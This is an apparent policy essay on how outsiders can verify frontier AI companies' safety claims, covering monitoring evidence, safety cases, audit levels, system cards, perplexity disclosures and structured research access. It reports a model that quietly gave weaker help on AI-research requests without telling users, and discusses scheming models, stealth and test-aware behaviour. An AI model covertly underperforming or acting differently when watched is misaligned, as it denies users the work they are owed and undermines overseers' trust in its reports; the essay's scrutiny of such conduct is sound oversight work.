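(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.082

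The logs are equally clean in both cases, so an outsider who sees the logs but has no evidence about the monitors cannot tell how reassuring the logs are. Training pressure on the chain of thought would weaken the evidence further, since it could make subversive reasoning harder to detect.

### Safety cases

A developer also has to combine claims like these into a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In September 2026, OpenAI said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", which suggests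 OpenAI's current documents do not yet meet that standard.

Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these. If both claims are right, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

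*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that took about four person-months, with little input from DeepMind. The reviewers disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

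CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight, whose losses were well below $1 billion. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above that amount. Both cases were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through, but not that a model could plan one without anyone noticing.

The reviewers found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked exceptional stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They also think black-box tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision.

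But much of the information the reviewers lacked could not have come from white-box access to the model. They could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also its tools and memory, which teams would use it, or how those teams would supervise it. DeepMind said that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean anything from use by one research group to use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. If it had not, even a fatal flaw in the argument might not have affected that decision.

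Feakins and colleagues criticise many AI safety cases for starting too late. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They argue that AI safety cases tend to rely on the developer having found nothing wrong at release. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. An outsider who sees only the finished document may be unable to tell whether this happened. Dated drafts and records of the changes staff made in response to them would be better evidence.

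Companies that build products on these models have a similar problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, points out that developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model that they could include in their own.

### How much can an audit conclude?

An auditor may have to keep most of the evidence confidential, so readers need some other way to judge how far to trust the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

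| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with chain of thought and logits; some documents | Standard tests and the documents revealed no glaring problems in one system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems |
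| AAL-2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, full safety cases, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and staff followed the rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The findings are very likely true, and there were no major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
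| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | The company kept to the agreed rules, even assuming it was trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody designing the checks knew about |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026, so their entries in the table are untested design goals.

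The level an outsider needs depends on the claim. An AAL-1 audit could produce useful evidence about a model's biological weapons abilities, though it might miss some. It would be much less useful for checking the claim that a company monitors all its internal agents. Even an AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the areas it samples are representative, and the company's worst monitoring gap may well be outside them. Full confidence in the monitoring claim probably requires AAL-3.

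### Objections to disclosure as a remedy

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), an influential critique of transparency as an ideal, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that even people who understand it may have no power to change it.

Giving the evidence to people who can interpret it is a fairly good answer to the problem of understanding. DeepMind's reviewers included specialists in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, and found problems that most readers would have missed. It is harder to give reviewers power over the decision, because a company can release a model even after an expert shows that a safety claim about it is false. Publishing the finding may help if customers, insurers or regulators act on it, but then their ability to act matters as much as the disclosure. This is why the definition of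 meaningful oversight includes an effect on a decision.

Ananny and Crawford also discuss how an organisation can hide an important fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. This is easy to do with training records, even by accident. An evaluator who spent five minutes on each of a million rollouts would need about 40 working years to read them all.

If training rewarded deception in one rollout in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 rollouts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one example. The evaluator would still have to recognise the example, and would have to choose the sample, since a developer could leave out the worst cases. Apollo Research suggests that evaluators could instead write instructions for an AI grader, which the developer would run on the training data. The developer could then return only the highest-scoring examples and those on which graders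 disagree. This leaves less to read and lowers the risk of leaks, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the grader properly.

A company can also choose which claims outsiders test. It might invite auditors to examine its best-protected product but not a riskier internal model, and the audit report could be accurate while leaving out the riskier model. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

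The best reply is to let someone other than the company set the questions. Apollo's four claims are an example, because an evaluator wrote them and could put the same list to any developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Evaluators can also disclose what they could not examine, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo do this. But none of this works if a company can decline to be audited.

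### Is "more internals" a single scale?

Access of a single kind can be ranked from less to more, as in the range from black-box to white-box, but there is no general way to rank different kinds of access against each other. A researcher with all of a model's weights can better check the claim about biological weapons than an auditor who has access only to the company's logs, code and staff, but the auditor can better check the claim about monitoring.

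Extra access can therefore add risk without helping anyone check the claim. Developers and evaluators would do better to agree on the claims first, then look for the least sensitive evidence that could settle each one.

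## Model cards, system cards and other public documents

Public documents are the least sensitive kind of evidence, because the developer has already decided that anyone may read them, including competitors. They are also the only kind available to most people, but readers can check only a small part of what they contain.

### From one or two pages to 319

System cards grew out of the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed as a standard form for documenting machine learning models. Developers would report results separately for different groups of people, so that potential users could compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual measures of performance. The paper included two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Separate results for the smile detector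 could show, for example, that it worked worse on older faces even if its overall accuracy was high.

Model cards were supposed to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists their nine sections, which describe the model and what it is for, the data used to train and test it, its performance and what affects it, and any ethical concerns or warnings for users.

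Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archive entry *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. These documents have grown longer, and their purpose has changed. In 2019, people read model cards to learn whether a model suited a particular use. System cards now mostly explain why the company thought the model was safe enough to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 begins its summary of results with the tests required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Results on cyberattacks, harmful requests and the behaviour of agents follow.

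Training data, by contrast, now gets less space. The original two-page format gave it its own section, while OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes it in one sentence.

Some companies also publish documents that argue for a conclusion about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment with eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also has sections on limitations and on what the company redacted. The report is much closer to a safety case than a system card is. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low and refers readers to that report for the reasons.

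### The Claude Fable 5.2 card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, with one system card for both. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, published a long critique, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He found no meaningful differences between the new card's section on training and those in earlier cards (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had not disclosed the parameter count, architecture or training data of Fable 5, so these presumably remain secret for Fable 5.2.

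The card contains much more detail about tests. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to complete a difficult task with the help of Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

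Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have changed its mind. This is a serious omission, because unless a company says in advance which results would cross a threshold, readers have to trust its judgement of what the results mean. Mowshowitz thinks these borderline decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he believes most of them turn out well.

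He does object to Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days before that judgment, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. METR's central estimate is just below a doubling and its upper figure is well above it, so the dispute depends on how each side measures acceleration and treats uncertainty. Readers cannot settle the dispute without Anthropic's records, but they know about it only because both sides published.

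The card's clearest information may be its comparisons between models. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. No outsider could have produced these figures. They are also hard to interpret, and cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common this awareness is.

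The table shows how far a reader could check some of the main statements about Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

| Statement | Could a reader check it? |
|---|---|
| Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity | Partly. Any customer can try to get past them, but a failed attempt does not show that nobody else could succeed |
| Participants could not have finished the biology task in time without Mythos | No. This is their own judgement, and readers cannot repeat the exercise |
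| 43% of audit transcripts showed awareness of testing that affected a choice | No. This requires the transcripts and the activations |
| METR and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model | Yes for METR, which published its own summary |
| AI has not accelerated research enough to cross Anthropic's threshold | No. This requires internal records |

Customers can also rerun public benchmarks on Fable. At Anthropic's listed launch prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a test of 1,000 questions, each with 500 tokens of input and 5,000 tokens of output, would cost about $204. A matching score would confirm that Anthropic reported the result accurately, but it would not show whether the training data included the questions or very similar ones.

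Companies also revise their cards after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publishing it, fixing figures that had the wrong model name and an error in the description of another result. OpenAI made a more important change to the Astra card six days after release, adding a warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Both companies listed the changes at the front of the document. Without those lists, a reader returning to a card of several hundred pages would probably never notice the changes.

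### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compared companies' public disclosures since 2023. The third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covers 13 companies and the flagship models they had in May 2025. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour.
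- 30 "model" indicators cover its properties, abilities, risks and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two members of the team then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and the average score rose by almost 10 points between the initial and final versions.

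The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

Totals hide large differences between subjects. This table gives the percentage of available points that selected companies earned.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | IBM | Average of all 13 |
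|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 31% |
| Size and contents of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 15% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 100% | 26% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% | 37% |
| Usage data | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 25% |
| Acceptable use policy | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 69% |

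Companies disclose the least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models, and the most about their rules for customers, which they have to publish anyway. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. IBM was open despite these pressures, but it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it had far less to protect than a company at the frontier. The companies thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

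The results also show that companies are selective about their tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, while publishing a risk could increase the company's legal liability. None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which the customer with the $204 benchmark would need to know.

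The index weakens one common security argument for secrecy. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights in enough detail to earn the index's point for that disclosure. The researchers think disclosure at this level reduces security little, if at all.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is poor evidence for Wan and colleagues' conclusion that transparency has deteriorated. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed. Fourteen had submitted their own reports in 2024, twice as many as in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. A better comparison would apply the 2025 indicators to the companies' 2024 disclosures.

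There is some direct evidence of decline, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the highest scorers.

The index also gives every indicator equal weight, so a company earns one point for publishing its terms of use and one for disclosing how much data it trained on. It measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe, so a company could earn a point for publishing a risk evaluation that showed its model to be dangerous.

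### The perplexity figures

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a kind of information that frontier developers had rarely shared. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually appear in a text, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 to three tokens, its perplexity is about 2.9, which means it is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, the average penalty on a model during the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text.

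Companies want to keep these figures private because they reveal how quickly the underlying technology is improving. When OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on 22 November, he acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but wrote that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

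Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. People outside OpenAI could not have seen this acceleration from benchmark scores alone, because a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right.

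But nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the figures, because the company measured perplexity on a fixed set of text from its own private codebase. OpenAI has a good reason to keep this text private, since a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly low perplexity. But readers have to trust OpenAI's measurements, and because the text comes from a codebase, some of the improvement might be specific to code.

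Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The objection about missing capabilities is well supported. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not affect pretraining loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much this matters. Among open-weight reasoning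 models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for closed models, which Ivanov is not sure of, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

A company could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would catch this easily, but might miss subtler versions without reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would do some good if a reasonable third party enforced it.

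Kaplan worries that a limit based on perplexity would encourage developers to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. This is a weak argument against publishing perplexity. A company can publish it together with capability scores, as Anthropic did, and readers can then see when the two diverge.

The risk of gaming also depends on how perplexity is used. A company has little reason to make its models look worse at prediction while no rule depends on perplexity. If a limit based on it took effect, self-reported figures would become much less trustworthy, so any agreement to use it would need someone outside the company to measure it.

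### What publication can and cannot do

The perplexity episode illustrates the case for public documents. Researchers whom OpenAI had not chosen could analyse the data without signing a contract or asking permission. With private disclosure, the developer or a regulator has to guess in advance who will notice a problem.

Publication also commits a company to what it has said. Once Anthropic has published a figure of 43%, it can't quietly report a different one for the same model later, and readers will expect a comparable figure for the next model. The commitment works best when the statement is specific. OpenAI wrote in its short safety overview for Astra that the model was "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", which would be hard to prove wrong later. It would be much easier to hold the company to a failure rate on a named test. US and EU policymakers now require some companies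 to publish the thresholds at which they consider a risk unacceptable.

The case against relying on these documents is that the company runs the tests, chooses which results to publish, and benefits if readers are reassured. Selective publication can lead readers to a wrong conclusion even if every number in the document is accurate. Suppose staff try 20 versions of a safety test on a dangerous model, and each version has an independent 5% chance of making it look safe. The chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If the company publishes only a result that makes the model look safe, readers can't tell from the document that it left out the others.

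An attestation helps with this problem if it covers what the company left out. A senior executive could state that the card includes every version of a test that staff ran, or that OpenAI's 13 perplexity figures cover every comparable model. This gives readers no new evidence, but it makes a named person responsible for a claim that could be false, where the company would otherwise have said nothing. Its value depends on whether anyone could discover that the claim was false and whether the executive would face consequences.

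An outside reviewer can compare the published document with the evidence behind it, including any redacted parts, as METR has done with Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewer can then say whether the omissions change the conclusion. Readers need to hear this directly from the reviewer. In the summary of its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic supports its judgement about AI research with one sentence, stating that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". A reader can't tell from that sentence who did the testing, or whether the testers would have described their findings that way.

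The reviewer could check some claims much better by testing the models than by reading documents. To check a perplexity figure, they could choose a text that the developer has never seen and ask for the log-probability that each model assigns to every token. They could then calculate the perplexity easily, without the weights or the training data. They would still need some control over how the developer runs the models to make sure that the answers came from the right ones.

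## Access through controlled interfaces

Checking a perplexity figure this way would be an example of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses the term for arrangements in which the developer keeps a model's weights and lets other people use the model only in limited ways.

The idea relies on a trained model being both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect the model's weights, but they can also run them on a suitable computer to write an essay or sort posts. Shevlane wants developers to let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it.

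Releasing only part of the information is a poor substitute for a controlled interface. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of it.

An ordinary commercial interface is a basic form of structured access. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's interface for GPT-3, which let the company approve users, ban uses such as spam, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Customers mostly need the model's answers, so few would pay for the operations that a research interface adds, such as reading activations or querying an old version of the model. Releasing the weights also allows all of these operations, but it ends the developer's control.

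### What researchers need

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They found that which operations matter depends heavily on the kind of research.

| Research | Aim | Access it often needs, beyond the model's answers | Papers that relied on an API alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make models behave as people want | Several kinds of fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, details of training | 0 of 19 |
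| Evaluation | Measure abilities and safety | Some fine-tuning, related models, some information about training data | 5 of 15 |
| Interpretability | Explain how a model works inside | Reading and changing weights and activations | 0 of 25 |
| Robustness | Make models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs | Fine-tuning, logits, gradients | 1 of 7 |

Almost half of the papers studied models that the researchers' own organisations had built, and another third used open models. Only one of the 18 academic papers relied on internal access. The sample leans towards company research because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited those papers.

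These counts also understate demand because experiments that researchers couldn't run don't lead to papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued. Fewer projects now depend on a closed model because open-weight models have improved a lot since 2023, but checking a claim about Claude or GPT still requires studying that model.

Researchers also need to know which model they are studying and how it was trained. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback and learned after publication that the model had never had that training. A research interface could prevent such mistakes by naming the exact version and describing its training. Bucknall and Trager also recommend giving researchers access to logits, fine-tuning and families of related models, and keeping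 old versions available so that others can repeat experiments.

### One request, step by step

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use could use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds the results to get a score, *s*. It converts the score into a probability that the prompt is a test, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ), so a score of 2 gives a probability of 88%.

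1. The evaluator writes 2,000 prompts, half of which look like tests, and a program that trains the probe. She debugs the program on an open-weight model.
2. She logs in and submits both. The interface checks that her project allows her to read activations from the layer she has chosen.
3. The developer's servers run the prompts and record the activations for the last token of each. If the layer has 4,096 activations per token, this produces about 8 million numbers, or 16 megabytes.
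4. The servers train the probe on 1,600 prompts and test it on the other 400.
5. The evaluator receives one number, the probe's accuracy, and the servers delete the activations.

Shevlane suggested letting researchers upload an analysis tool, which the developer runs before returning the results. This works well for evaluators who know what they are looking for. Exploratory research is harder, because researchers may need to see the raw activations before deciding what to measure. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that interpretability work currently required "full code access", while another thought researchers could map some structures without seeing the exact numbers.

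A fine-tuning request works similarly. The evaluator uploads perhaps 500 examples, and the servers train a separate copy of the model on them. She can query the copy until the project ends but can't download it. Customers continue to use the original.

### What can still leak

If the evaluator asked for raw activations from all 60 layers of a model, for prompts of 1,000 tokens each, she would receive almost a terabyte of data, which would reveal the number of layers and the width of each. Even the finished probe would reveal the width, because it contains one learned number for each activation, much as log-probabilities once revealed the hidden dimension of OpenAI's models. A developer can avoid this by returning only the probe's accuracy.

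A model's answers can leak its abilities however the developer handles access to its activations. If an evaluator fine-tunes a copy to stop refusing requests, that copy carries the same risks as any other helpful-only model.

Information also leaks to the developer, which can read the evaluator's prompts. If secret test questions end up in its training data, even by accident, the next model's score on them will mean little. The evaluator also can't tell whether the servers ran the model the developer promised. Working at the developer's offices might make substituting another model harder, but the developer would still control the machines.

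### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The developer loads encrypted weights, the evaluator loads encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, so both sides can confirm that it is the program they agreed on.

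A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to a specific set of weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the developer sends a proof that those weights produced the answer. The evaluator can check the proof without learning the weights, but the developer still needs to see the question.

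| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What the evaluator learns | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research interface | Questions and results | Results | The developer's word about which model it ran |
| Secure enclave | Agreed results only | Results, and that the agreed program ran | The chip and its physical security |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Questions and results | Results, and that the committed weights produced them | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

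Enclaves are much closer to practical use with large models. Nvidia has built the feature into its data-centre chips since the H100, and the slowdown is usually modest because the chip performs the same calculations with or without it. But a frontier model runs on many chips, so the system also has to protect the connections between them.

Physical security is a bigger problem, because the developer often controls the building where the server is. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using physical access to the server and equipment that cost less than $1,000.

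Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this weakness but require far more computation. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could generate a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take more than ten days on one machine, and many frontier models are probably much larger.

To reduce the computation, an evaluator could collect all 1,000 answers first and then demand proofs for 100 chosen at random. If the developer had used a different model for 5% of the answers, the evaluator would have a better than 99% chance of detecting the substitution (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994).

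Neither technology shows that the tested weights are the ones customers use. To show that, the developer would also have to tie its public service to the same fingerprint or commitment.

### RUSI's framework for secure access

Hurel and colleagues tried to give developers and evaluators a common way to discuss these risks. They consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and identified seven risks: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins, and access that continues after the work ends. They treat real-world harm, such as a cyberattack, as a possible outcome of these risks.

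The framework uses the three access levels that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed. AL1 provides queries and basic documents. AL2 adds log-probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning and more detailed documents, so most research interfaces would belong at this level. AL3 provides the weights, the training data and comprehensive records of development.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of the ratings:

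| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | Not applicable |

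Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some categories are too broad for deciding real requests. "Reading internals" covers both downloading the weights and viewing a few activations. The high rating for theft makes sense for the weights, but a developer that used it to refuse the probe experiment would misread the risk. Likewise, fine-tuning a temporary copy is much less dangerous than fine-tuning the model that customers use.

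The proposed safeguards are mostly ordinary security measures. Logins should expire automatically, developers should log and review sessions, and fine-tuning should run in an isolated environment. Evaluators should pass a security assessment before they get access, and should tell the developer about any dangerous abilities they find within an agreed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical controls and have developers and evaluators share most of the rest.

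They also recommend that the industry agree on what terms like "adequate access" mean, adopt common security practices, and share information about incidents so that evidence can replace some of the expert judgement in the ratings. But they don't say how much access is sufficient, and an evaluator could meet all of the framework's security requirements and still have no right to see any activations.

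### Researcher programmes and the safe harbour

Several companies run programmes that give selected researchers cheaper or broader access. OpenAI has offered subsidised use of its models, and in February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted security researchers use more permissive models.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get accepted, and that people without contacts might never hear back. The evidence is informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the suspicion was common but not how often favouritism occurred.

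Researchers can also test public models without joining a programme, but this carries risks of its own. Companies' terms of service often prohibit the behaviour that safety testing requires, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous answers. Longpre and colleagues say that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They proposed two commitments:

- A legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
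- A technical safe harbour, in which it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Universities or nonprofits could decide who qualifies, or the company could offer a transparent appeals process.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a version of the proposal, reports that OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research". Meta and Anthropic still reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that few companies enabled outside researchers to test their systems.

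In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that the safe harbour also covers research into safety and unexpected behaviour.

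Companies can therefore adopt the legal half of the 2024 proposal in a ready-made form, but adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne did not mention account suspensions in its announcement. Most researchers are probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued. A safe harbour also protects only the use of access that people already have, so it would not help anyone who needs access to activations.

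### Claude Mythos and the limits on Fable

Vetted organisations can get access to Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, through two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one for cybersecurity teams and one for life scientists. Accepted organisations pay the same launch price as Fable customers. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which could deter evaluators who want to keep their test questions secret.

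A government can override a developer's decision about who gets access to a model. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 after a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and was still negotiating access for its other partners.

Neither verification programme is for AI researchers, who faced a separate problem that month. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would detect requests related to developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported objections from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic soon promised to make the limits visible and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

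Making the limits visible was the most important correction, because a researcher who receives a refusal at least knows that the experiment failed. But the limits remained. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* argues that Anthropic should have set up a programme to exempt academics and nonprofit staff from them.

### Should outsiders have the same models as insiders?

Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, goes further, arguing that outside safety researchers and auditors should have roughly the same access as a developer's own staff. The argument is more about using models to do research than about examining them. If AI speeds up research enormously, outsiders with older models will fall far behind the companies they are trying to check.

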